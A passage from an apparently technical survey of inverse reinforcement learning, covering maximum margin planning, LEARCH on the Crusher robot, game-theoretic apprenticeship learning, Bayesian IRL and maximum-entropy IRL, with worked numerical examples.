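It isn't enough for the teacher's path to be the cheapest, because if all costs are zero, every path is. Maximum margin planning therefore requires the teacher's path to be cheaper than each alternative by a margin. The margin is the alternative's loss, L(ξ), which in the simplest version is the number of map cells on path ξ that are not on the teacher's path. If f(ξ) lists the feature totals along a path and w lists the cost per unit of each feature, the requirement for the teacher's path ξ_E is

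w · f(ξ_E) ≤ w · f(ξ) − L(ξ) for every path ξ

A path with two cells off the teacher's route must cost at least 2 more than that route, and a path with forty must cost at least 40 more. This is reasonable because a path that follows the teacher's route most of the way is probably almost as good.

A fixed margin of 1 would also be impossible to satisfy. Kolter, Abbeel and Ng point out in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion* that the set of all policies includes the expert's own, which can't score 1 better than itself. If the program penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, its exact solution sets all the weights to zero. Scaling the margin by the loss avoids this, since the expert's path has zero loss and so its required margin is zero.

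Often no weights satisfy every requirement, so the method minimizes the shortfalls. For N demonstrated paths ξ₁ to ξ_N, the objective is

minimize (1/N) Σ [w · f(ξᵢ) − min (w · f(ξ) − Lᵢ(ξ))] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where the inner minimum is over all paths between the same endpoints as ξᵢ. The term in square brackets is the largest shortfall for that demonstration, or zero if there is none. It is never smaller than the loss of the path the robot would actually plan, so reducing it limits how far the robot strays from the teacher's route. The last term penalizes large weights. Without it, multiplying all the weights by a large number could turn a tiny cost advantage into any required margin.

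### One step of learning

A map has far too many paths to check individually, but an ordinary planner can find the one with the largest shortfall. Each round of learning has four steps:

1. Subtract the loss from the cost map, which makes cells off the teacher's path cheaper.
2. Plan the cheapest path on the altered map.
3. Compare the feature totals of this path, ξ*, with those of the teacher's path.
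4. Update the weights to w − η[f(ξᵢ) − f(ξ*) + λw], where η is the step size. With several demonstrations, average the differences in features first.

The update lowers the cost of features that appear more on the teacher's path than on the planned path, and raises the cost of features that appear more on the planned path. It is a subgradient step, the equivalent of a gradient descent step for functions with corners.

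Suppose the teacher follows a road for 5 cells instead of taking a shortcut across 3 cells of grass. The shortcut's loss is 3. Road and grass both start with a cost of 2 per cell, the step size is 0.1, and λ is small enough to ignore.

| Rounds completed | Road, per cell | Grass, per cell | Teacher's path | Shortcut | Shortcut minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
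| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 5.7 |

In each round, the planner picks the shortcut on the altered map, so the cost of road falls by 0.1 × 5 and the cost of grass rises by 0.1 × 3. After two rounds, the teacher's path has a lower cost on the real map, but the difference is only 2.8, less than the required 3. The third round raises the difference above 3, and the planner then picks the teacher's path even with the loss subtracted.

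The objective is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Ratliff and colleagues also considered a teacher who corrects the robot after every trip. If some weights satisfy all the margins, the robot's total loss over n trips grows only slightly faster than the square root of n, so its average loss per trip shrinks toward zero.

In their first test, the planner learned to stay on roads from a single route drawn on a satellite image, and to hide among trees from a different route. Both behaviors carried over to a part of the image not used in training.

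Ratliff and colleagues then used laser scans taken from a helicopter to compare maximum margin planning with two alternatives. The first, behavioral cloning, used a classifier to predict the teacher's next move. The classifier typically got 70 to 85 percent of moves right, but its routes were poor. In the second, a trainer labeled regions as low, medium or high cost. The resulting cost map looked right but led to much worse routes than maximum margin planning, even though the trainer had already seen the costs that method learned. People can easily see that grass should cost more than road, but they find it much harder to judge how long a detour is worth taking to avoid the grass.

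### Nonlinear costs

A linear cost can't represent that grass is easy to cross on flat ground but dangerous on a slope, unless the designer adds a feature for that combination. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) extended the method with boosting, which builds a complicated function by adding up simple ones. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) described a simpler family of nonlinear algorithms called LEARCH.

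LEARCH also plans a path with the loss subtracted, but it updates the costs differently. It labels the feature readings along the planned path +1 and those along the teacher's path −1. It then fits a function h to these labels with any regression method, such as a small neural network, and adds a fraction of h to the logarithm of the cost:

log c(f) ← log c(f) + ηh(f)

Working with the logarithm of the cost keeps every cost positive, as planners such as A* require. It also lets costs differ by large factors, because adding to a logarithm multiplies the cost. If each round halves the cost of road and doubles the cost of grass, the ratio of grass cost to road cost grows by a factor of 64 in three rounds.

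Ratliff and colleagues compared linear and exponential costs using only blurred versions of a grayscale satellite image as features. The linear costs were so nearly uniform that the planner minimized distance. The exponential costs reproduced the teacher's behavior on new terrain after six rounds.

### Demonstrations that no cost function explains

People often draw routes a few percent longer than necessary. Suppose a teacher goes around a building through 12 cells of grass when 10 would do, and all the grass looks the same to the robot. The longer route has a higher total cost whatever positive cost the robot assigns to grass. Because the teacher's path always has two more cells of grass than the planned one, every round of learning lowers the cost of grass. Eventually that cost is so low that the planner cuts across grass elsewhere, contradicting other demonstrations it could have reproduced.

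LEARCH avoids this by dividing each path's feature counts by their overall size before comparing them. Both routes then count as "all grass", so the cost stays the same. To allow for small errors by the teacher, LEARCH can also replace the teacher's exact path with the lowest-cost path in a corridor around it. This makes the objective non-convex, but the solutions were satisfactory in practice when there were more than a few demonstrations.

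Neither change helps when the teacher's choices vary. Suppose the teacher in the earlier example takes the road on six trips out of ten and the shortcut on the other four. If λ is small, the objective is lowest when the road's cost is lower by exactly 3, the same result as for a teacher who always takes the road. If the teacher takes each route five times, the shortfalls add up to the same total over a wide range of costs, and the penalty on large weights pushes the costs toward zero.

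The learned costs therefore don't reflect how often the teacher chose each route. This matters little for a robot that needs one good path, but it is a serious weakness when predicting what people will do. Ziebart and colleagues later found that maximum margin planning predicted taxi routes less accurately than their own method.

### Crusher

The largest test of these methods used Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road robot developed for a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. According to *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010), the program aimed to get a robot safely through rough terrain in the least time, given waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometers apart. Satellite images and aerial laser scans let Crusher plan around obstacles before its own sensors could detect them. Engineers had typically spent several days per site tuning the costs for this overhead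 data. With LEARCH, an operator instead drew example routes on an aerial image and could reuse them to learn costs from any combination of the available data.

The best version for Crusher took the exponential of a mostly linear function that included a few decision trees for special cases. More flexible functions often fitted the training routes better but did worse on new ones.

Ratliff and colleagues compared learned and hand-tuned costs for an area of about 60 square kilometers, using new routes drawn by a team member who had not worked on the overhead costs. The average loss, which here measured distance from the drawn routes, was 0.551 with the learned costs and 0.675 with the hand-tuned ones. Crusher also drove two courses with each kind of map:

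| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no overhead map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly farther but faster, and its total cost was 23 percent lower on the first course and 15 percent lower on the second. Two courses are a small sample, and the costs in the table came from Crusher's onboard perception system, which engineers had tuned by hand, so the comparison is valid only if they judged the terrain up close correctly. In broader tests monitored by the program's sponsor, Crusher drove more than 600 kilometers with learned maps. *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through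 Dynamic Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2009) extended the approach to onboard sensors, whose picture of the terrain is incomplete and changes as the robot moves.

### Teaching a four-legged robot at two levels

Drawing a route for a wheeled vehicle is easy, but even an expert would struggle to specify every footstep of a four-legged robot on rocky ground. In 2007, Kolter and colleagues solved this problem for LittleDog, a small robot with three motors in each leg, by planning the body's path separately from the footsteps.

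An expert could give advice about either. At the upper level, the expert drew a path for the body. At the lower level, the expert looked for places where the robot had stepped badly and pointed out a better foothold. If s′ is the better foothold and s″ is any other within reach, this advice means

w · φ(s′) ≥ w · φ(s″) + 1 − slack

where the slack allows for mistakes in the advice. The reward for a body position was an average over the footholds around it, so both kinds of advice provided information about the same weights.

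The training data were one body path and 20 corrected footsteps, which took about ten minutes to collect. The robot then had to cross the training terrain and a much harder one:

| Advice used | Training terrain | Test terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.0 s | 35.3 s |
| Footsteps only | 33.5 s | 45.7 s |
| Path only | fell | fell |
| None | 40.3 s | fell |

With footstep advice alone, the robot chose good footholds but took a roundabout route across the test terrain. Kolter and colleagues had earlier spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand without significantly outperforming this result. The experiment used only one terrain, but it shows how much a robot can learn from a few well-chosen corrections, since each one addresses a mistake the robot makes.

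### Apprenticeship learning as a game

The robot planners still tried to copy the teacher. Syed and Schapire, who objected that feature matching copies a bad expert's faults, looked for a policy that could do better than the expert. They described the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy π, possibly a mixture, and an adversary picks the reward weights to make the learner look as bad as possible compared with the expert:

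maximize over π the minimum over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ_E]

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The adversary's best choice is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest, so the learner's guaranteed gain equals its smallest lead.

Suppose the expert's feature expectations, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are (0.5, 0.5), and the learner has a policy available at (0.6, 0.7). A learner that matches features aims for (0.5, 0.5) and so earns what the expert earns. The policy at (0.6, 0.7) is higher by 0.1 on the first feature and 0.2 on the second, so it earns at least 0.1 more than the expert whatever the weights are. The learner doesn't have to resolve the reward ambiguity, because this policy is better under every reward the adversary can choose.

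The learner can always do at least as well as the expert. For any fixed weights, an optimal policy scores at least as high as the expert's, and von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a single mixture of policies does so for every choice of weights.

Syed and Schapire found such a mixture with the multiplicative-weights algorithm:

1. Start with equal weights on all the features.
2. Find an optimal policy for the reward with these weights.
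3. Compute the policy's lead over the expert on each feature.
4. Multiply each weight by β raised to the power of the lead, where β is less than 1. Rescale the weights to add up to 1 and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, return a mixture that gives every policy found the same probability.

For example, if the first policy is at (0.9, 0.4), it is 0.4 above the expert on the first feature and 0.1 below on the second. With β = 0.5, the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.41 and 0.59, so the second feature counts for more in choosing the next policy.

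The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, k, while the bound for the 2004 algorithm grows roughly with k log k. Going from 15 to 64 features raises the number of rounds by about half and the 2004 bound more than sixfold. The difference comes from updating the weights by multiplication, which means a feature that starts with 1/64 of the weight can become important after a few doublings.

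### What the learner has to know already

This improvement depends on knowing whether more of each feature is good or bad. A designer who isn't sure can include both the feature and its negative. In the example, the policy at (0.6, 0.7) then trails the expert by 0.1 and 0.2 on the two negated features, and the adversary can put all the weight on the second. Any policy whose feature values differ from the expert's does worse on at least one feature, so the guaranteed gain is zero and the learner goes back to copying the expert.

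Syed and Schapire's driving experiment shows how much this prior knowledge contributes. They told the learner that speed was good and that collisions and leaving the road were bad. One expert drove slowly, hit cars 2.23 times per second and left the road 8 times per second. Feature matching reproduced all of this, while the new algorithm drove at medium speed without hitting a car or leaving the road. But it drove the same way without an expert, which suggests the good driving came from the designer's features rather than the demonstration.

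The algorithm did use information from a second expert, who drove fast and ignored other cars. It kept the expert's speed but reduced collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

The game can also give bad results if the features omit something important. An expert may drive slowly because the road is icy, but a learner that has no feature for ice and treats speed as good will try to go faster. The designer's choice of units also affects the result, as it does in feature matching.

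### Solving the game with one linear program

A year later, Syed and colleagues replaced the repeated rounds with a single linear program. Its unknowns are B, the guaranteed gain, and x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the learner takes action a in state s:

maximize B, subject to

B ≤ Σ x(s, a)φᵢ(s) − μ_E,ᵢ for every feature i

Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′)P(s | s′, a′) for every state s

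with no x(s, a) below zero. The sum on the left of the second constraint is over the actions in s, and p₀(s) is the probability of starting there. This constraint says that visits to a state must come from starting there or arriving from another step. In the two-state world, an agent that starts in L and goes straight to R switches once in L and stays 9 discounted times in R. For R, the constraint gives 9 = 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 9). Dividing x(s, a) by the total for all actions in s gives the probability of choosing a, so the answer is a single policy instead of a mixture.

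On a 48 by 48 grid with a separate feature for every square, the linear program took 11 seconds to find a policy with at least 95 percent of the expert's value. The fastest multiplicative-weights version took more than 1,100 seconds.

The linear program, however, did worse than multiplicative weights when the expert was far from optimal. In a driving test with weights drawn at random, an expert who drove fast but hit cars and left the road scored 8.25 on average. The linear program's policy scored 8.84 and the multiplicative-weights policy 9.83. This expert already drove at top speed, so no policy could beat it on speed and B could not exceed zero. Any equally fast policy that was no worse on the other two features was a solution, so the program could return one that wasn't the best. Syed and colleagues recommended the linear program for large problems and multiplicative weights when the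 expert might be poor.

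## 2001 to 2009: Assigning probabilities to reward functions

Syed and Schapire dealt with ambiguity about the reward function by planning for the worst one an adversary could choose. Other researchers instead assigned a probability to each possible reward function and updated the probabilities as they observed the expert.

These updates follow Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a prior, the probability of each reward before any observations. The observer then multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices if that reward is the true one. The posterior is the result, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

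### Choices as constraints on utilities

Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, applied this idea to decision trees, which are diagrams of a short series of choices and chance events. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* describes earlier work on a related problem by Chajewska, Koller and Ron Parr, who assumed a probability distribution over a person's utility functions and refined it by asking questions. The 2001 method refined the distribution by using the person's decisions instead.

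The method described in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005) assumes that each observed decision has a higher expected utility than its alternatives. Every decision therefore gives an inequality that excludes some utility functions.

Suppose a patient's utility is 1 for full health and 0 for death, and an observer wants to know u, the utility of living with a chronic illness. At first, the observer considers all values of u from 0 to 1 equally likely. The patient refuses an operation with a 30 percent chance of a cure and a 70 percent chance of death, so u must be above 0.3. The patient then accepts an operation with an 80 percent chance of a cure and a 20 percent chance of death, so u must be below 0.8. All values from 0.3 to 0.8 are still equally likely, and their average is 0.55.

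Ng and Russell had derived similar inequalities a year earlier, but they picked one reward function from those that satisfied them. Here the prior determines how probable each remaining utility function is. The inequalities are valid only if the person makes no mistakes. If the patient later refuses an operation with a 90 percent chance of a cure, u would have to be above 0.9, and no value of u would fit all three decisions. Hansen and colleagues handled such conflicts by allowing that the person's preferences might have changed.

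### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to MDPs and to experts who make mistakes. They assumed that the expert is more likely to choose actions with higher values:

P(a | s, r) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s, b)), summing over the actions b

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, if the reward function is r. α is the observer's confidence in the expert. If α is 0, the expert chooses at random, and if α is very large, the expert almost always chooses the best action. This is called the noisily rational model. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, traces its use for human decisions to work by Luce in 1959. Rust's model of Harold Zurcher also used the logit formula, but Rust's values took account of the unobserved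 terms in future months. Ramachandran and Amir calculated their values as if an expert who may choose a worse action now will behave perfectly from the next step on.

They also assumed that the expert is pursuing the reward rather than exploring, and that the expert's policy doesn't change over time. The likelihood of a recording is then the product of the probabilities of the individual choices.

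Suppose a driver regularly chooses between a highway and a back road, and the observer starts with two equally probable reward functions. Under reward A, the highway's value is 1 higher than the back road's, and under reward B it is 1 lower. With α = 1, the driver takes the highway with probability 0.73 under A and 0.27 under B. Each highway trip therefore multiplies the odds in favor of A by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7.

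| Highway trips observed | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% |

If the driver takes the back road on the fourth trip, the probability of A falls back to 88 percent. A single mistake only makes the true reward less probable, whereas in Ng and Russell's first algorithm it could rule that reward out.

The result also depends on α and the prior. With α = 0.5, three highway trips raise the probability of A only to 82 percent. With α = 1 and a prior probability of 10 percent for A, they raise it to 69 percent.

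Multiplying the probabilities can make the observer overconfident, because it treats each choice as separate evidence. The commuter with two equally good routes home always takes the one past the bakery. After ten trips, a reward that makes the bakery route better by 1 is about 45 times as likely as one that makes the routes equal. But if the commuter picked a route once and stuck to it, the last nine trips provide no new information.

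Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior also wrongly treats the denominator of the choice probability as a constant, although it depends on the reward. In the two-state world, a reward of 0 in both states and a reward of 1 in both states predict the same random behavior. The action values are 0 in the first case and 10 in the second, so if α = 1 and the denominator is left out, a single observation makes the second reward look about 22,000 times as likely as the first. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) avoids this error by using the complete logit formula.

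### Choosing a prior

Ramachandran and Amir suggested different priors for different problems. An observer who knows nothing about the rewards can treat all values between −r_max and r_max as equally likely. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a bell-shaped Gaussian prior or a sharply peaked Laplacian prior works better. For a planning task with a few goals, they suggested a prior that favors values near the two ends of the range.

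The Laplacian prior makes the probability of a reward fall exponentially with its absolute value, much as Ng and Russell's linear program penalized the sum of absolute rewards. Ramachandran and Amir wrote that the linear program returns the most probable reward under this prior when the expert is optimal and the policy is fully known. The two methods are not exactly equivalent, because the program's objective keeps rising in proportion to the expert's margin, while the logit probability levels off near 1.

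### Why the average reward is enough to choose a policy

A learner that assigns a probability to every reward function still has to choose a single policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it can average the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and plan with the average. A fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the possible reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. A policy that is optimal for the average reward function therefore has the highest expected value in every state.

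This can lead to a better decision than planning with the most probable reward. Suppose a robot can go to one of three places:

| Destination | Reward under A (60%) | Reward under B (40%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A robot that plans with the most probable reward goes to X and has a 40 percent chance of getting nothing. If it plans with the average reward instead, it goes to Z, which is good under both A and B, though not the best destination under either.

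Ramachandran and Amir claimed that this policy minimizes the expected loss however the losses in different states are combined. Their argument works when the losses are added, as in their experiments. If only the largest loss counts, a policy that does badly in several states under only one reward function can have a lower expected loss than a policy that does badly in at least one state under every reward function.

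### The PolicyWalk algorithm

The posterior is too complicated for a formula to give its average, so Ramachandran and Amir estimated it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that wanders randomly among the possibilities and spends more time at the probable ones. Their version, PolicyWalk, works on a grid of possible reward functions:

1. Start with a random reward function and find its optimal policy.
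2. Pick a neighboring reward function on the grid at random.
3. Compute the action values of the current policy under the new reward. If some action is now better than the policy's choice, update the policy.
4. If the new reward has a higher posterior probability, move to it. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one.
5. Return to step 2. After many rounds, average the reward functions visited.

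For example, if the new reward is half as probable as the current one, the algorithm moves to it half the time. The algorithm needs only the ratio of the two probabilities, so it never has to add up the probabilities of all the reward functions. It also saves work by keeping track of the optimal policy for the current reward. A small change in the reward often leaves that policy optimal, and when it doesn't, the old policy is a good starting point for finding the new one.

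Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states, N. The proof requires r_max to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They didn't regard this as a real restriction because multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But rescaling does change how strongly a noisily rational expert prefers good actions. With 1,000 states, r_max = 0.001, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, two action values can differ by at most 0.02, so the expert picks the better action at most 50.5 percent of the time. Raising α to compensate makes the bound grow exponentially with N, so the guarantee covers only experts whose choices reveal very little about the rewards.

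### Tests on random problems and adventure games

For their main experiment, Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution. They used two kinds of expert, one that had learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian inference with a uniform prior estimated the true rewards much more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value.

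This was a hard test for the older algorithm, which assumes an optimal expert and works best when most rewards are zero. Ramachandran and Amir didn't compare their method with feature matching or maximum margin planning, which are more tolerant of imperfect experts.

In a second experiment, they showed how a prior can represent knowledge about a task. The agent explored a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. Some details of the state often don't matter, such as whether a door is still locked once the agent has the treasure. Ramachandran and Amir therefore linked the rewards of states that differ in only one detail, using an Ising prior, which physicists developed to model magnets. With this prior, they recovered the rewards significantly better than with the uniform and Gaussian priors.

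### Adjusting the reward until the policies match

Also in 2007, Neu and Szepesvári, in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, used the same logit formula to find a single reward function. They looked for reward weights that minimize the difference between the learner's policy π and the expert's observed policy π_E:

loss = Σ μ_E(s) [π(a | s) − π_E(a | s)]², summing over states and actions

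where μ_E(s) is the share of time the expert spent in state s. Behavioral cloning can minimize the same loss by adjusting the policy directly. Neu and Szepesvári adjusted the reward weights and computed the policy from them, so the learner also has a sensible policy in states the expert avoided.

The algorithm repeatedly solves the MDP for the current weights, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. In 1998, Russell had suggested differentiating through the planner, and the logit formula makes this possible. For a linear reward, the rate at which Q*(s, a) changes with the weight on a feature is the expected discounted total of that feature after taking a and then acting optimally. Neu and Szepesvári proved that this rate exists for almost all weights. The exceptions are weights at which a tie between actions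 creates a corner in the value function.

In the two-state world, suppose the observer sees the agent switch from L to R 90 percent of the time and stay in L the rest. Let the reward be 0 in L and w in R, with α = 1. If w starts at 1, the predicted probability of switching is 71 percent. Counting only the choices in L, a step of size 5 raises w to 1.70 and the probability to 82 percent. Further steps bring w toward 2.44, where the predicted probability matches the observed 90 percent.

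Ordinary gradient steps depend on the units in which the designer measures the features. Neu and Szepesvári therefore also used natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy instead of the weights. They criticized feature matching for its sensitivity to units and compared the two approaches on a 10 by 10 grid with five features. Each learner saw ten runs of 100 steps. The average losses were:

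| Features given to the learner | Natural gradients | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| Mixed together by a linear transformation | 0.000 | 0.070 |
| Disturbed by random noise | 0.016 | 0.247 |

These figures measure agreement with the expert's policy, which favors Neu and Szepesvári's method because it minimizes disagreement, whereas feature matching aims at equal value. But they also gave feature matching an advantage by reporting the best policy it found in 100 rounds. Their method also did better on a simulated sailing problem, though the lake was only 4 by 4.

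The loss isn't convex, so the algorithm can get stuck. In the two-state example, if w starts at 20, the agent switches almost every time, so small changes in w have almost no effect and the steps are tiny. Ratia and colleagues replaced the squared difference with the logarithm of the likelihood and got the best results in all the problems they studied. Both versions assign probabilities one action at a time, which can cause label bias, a problem Ziebart and colleagues set out to avoid in 2008.

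### Do people infer goals this way?

Psychologists used the same mathematics to study how people understand one another. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people infer others' goals from their actions by assuming that others plan approximately rationally. They had published a first version of this idea, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, two years before Ramachandran and Amir's work.

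In the 2009 experiments, participants watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations in which the alien was heading for one of three marked goals, A, B or C. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

Some mazes had a solid wall and others had a wall with a gap. If the alien went around a solid wall, participants judged A and B about equally likely to be its goal, because the same path led to both. If it went around a wall with a gap, they judged B less likely, because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. Their inferences depended on the paths available to the alien as well as the one it took.

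Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models. Three used Bayesian inference with noisily rational planning but differed in the goals they allowed: a single fixed goal, a goal that could change along the way, or a fixed goal with a possible subgoal. In the fourth, the alien's goal was whatever it had most recently moved toward.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the longer path first and then judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched the alien travel to a goal by up to four paths, some of which made a detour through the same place. They then predicted whether it would take a direct or an indirect path from a new starting point. The correlations with people's average ratings were:

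| Experiment | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Possible subgoal | Latest movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal during the movement | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Future path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The latest-movement rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, and most of the difference came from a few animations. For example, when an alien had gone around a gap and was now moving in a direction that fitted both A and B, people still favored A. The rule didn't predict this because it ignored the earlier detour. The third experiment is stronger evidence for inverse planning, because people expected a detour more strongly as they saw more paths through the same place, as the subgoal model predicted.

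No single model did best in all three experiments, so people seem to use different assumptions about goals in different situations. The instructions told participants that the alien was intelligent, and in the first two experiments the possible goals were marked on the screen. The models also had parameters fitted to the ratings. The results support inverse planning as a description of people's average judgments in simple mazes, but the experiments didn't test whether such inferences recover real people's true goals.

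### Computing time and remaining uncertainty

Choosing among three goals requires solving only a few planning problems, but searching over the rewards of every state may require solving thousands. Neu and Szepesvári called this a significant barrier for all methods based on inverse reinforcement learning. Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed dividing the recordings into smaller groups that much simpler reward functions could explain. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sampled action values instead of rewards, because calculating rewards from action values is much easier than the reverse. This method scaled better than PolicyWalk and also worked in continuous spaces.

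The results would depend on the prior even with faster computers, because observations can't distinguish between rewards that predict the same choices. Each observation multiplies the probabilities of two such rewards by the same number, so their ratio never changes. In the two-state world, rewards of 0 and 1 predict the same behavior as rewards of 5 and 6. A Laplacian prior makes the first pair more probable, and it remains more probable by the same factor after a million observations.

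A similar problem arises with choices the expert always rejects, such as the side street the commuter never takes. If the usual route has a value of 10 and α = 1, after 1,000 trips the observer can conclude that the side street's value is probably below about 3, but can't distinguish −50 from −500. If the prior treats all values from −100 to 10 as equally likely, its posterior average is about −50. If the prior extends to −1,000, the average is about −500.

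If the city closes the usual route and the only way home besides the side street has a value of −200, a learner with the first prior takes the side street and a learner with the second avoids it. A designer could see from the wide posterior, but not from the average reward, that the recordings don't show which choice is right.

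## 2008 to 2010: Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used a single set of reward weights to assign a probability to each path the expert might take, whereas Bayesian methods assign a probability to every possible reward function. They wanted to predict taxi drivers' routes, so they needed to know how likely each route was as well as which one was best.

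Ziebart and colleagues started from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's feature totals. If f(ξ) lists the totals along a path ξ, and f_E lists the expert's averages over all recorded paths, the requirement is

Σ P(ξ) f(ξ) = f_E, summing over all paths ξ

Usually many distributions satisfy this. Suppose a commuter can take a route with no tolls, one toll or two tolls, and pays an average of 0.5 tolls per trip. Three of the distributions that fit are:

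| Distribution | No tolls | One toll | Two tolls | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 bits |
| C | 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 1.30 bits |

Distribution A rules out the one-toll route and B rules out the two-toll route, but the average does not justify excluding either. With only three routes, an observer could count how often the commuter takes each one. A city has too many routes to record, so a forecaster needs a rule for assigning probabilities to routes that nobody has been seen taking.

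The rule Ziebart and colleagues chose was the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution:

H = −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ)

Entropy is zero when one path is certain and highest when all paths are equally likely. The maximum-entropy principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts, because any other choice adds a preference that the facts don't support. In the toll example, that distribution is C.

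### Where the reward comes from

Lagrange multipliers are a standard tool for maximizing a quantity under constraints. Each constraint goes into the objective, multiplied by an unknown number. There is one multiplier for each feature, together called w, and another, λ, for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1:

−Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ) + w · (Σ P(ξ) f(ξ) − f_E) + λ(Σ P(ξ) − 1)

At the maximum, a small change in the probability of any path makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) is zero:

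−log P(ξ) − 1 + w · f(ξ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(ξ), and choosing λ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

P(ξ) = exp(w · f(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(ξ))

The exponent w · f(ξ) is the path's total reward if w contains the reward weights. But in the derivation, w contains the multipliers that make the averages match, and the commuter need not have a reward function.

In the toll example, w is −0.83, so each additional toll multiplies a route's probability by about 0.43. In general, paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and every possible path has a nonzero probability, so a single unusual detour can't rule out the model.

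### Fitting the weights

To find the weights, an algorithm can maximize the likelihood of the recorded paths. The average log-probability of a recorded path is

w · f_E − log Z(w)

and its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, is

f_E − Σ P(ξ) f(ξ)

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's observed feature totals minus the totals expected under the model. If the expected number of tolls is higher than the number the commuter pays, the weight on tolls goes down. At a weight of zero, all three routes are equally likely and the expected number of tolls is 1 per trip. The commuter averages 0.5, so a step of size 1 changes the weight by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The expected number of tolls is then 0.68, and the next step lowers the weight to −0.68. The steps continue toward −0.83, where the expected number of tolls is 0.5.

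When the gradient reaches zero, the model matches the expert's feature totals, so Abbeel and Ng's 2004 guarantee applies to a learner that follows the model.

The search can't get stuck at a false optimum when actions have predictable effects. With one feature, the second derivative of the log-likelihood is minus the variance of that feature under the model. A variance is never negative, so the curve never bends upward and has no separate lower peaks. With several features, the same holds in every direction. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009), describe this as one of the main advantages over the Bayesian and gradient methods of 2007, whose fitting problems aren't convex.

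The expert's averages contain sampling errors because they come from a limited number of recordings. Ziebart and colleagues noted that the number of recordings needed to keep these errors small grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Matching the averages exactly can still be a mistake. If a commuter happens to pay no tolls in ten recorded trips, an exact match requires toll routes to have zero probability. No finite weight achieves this, so the weight on tolls keeps falling without limit.

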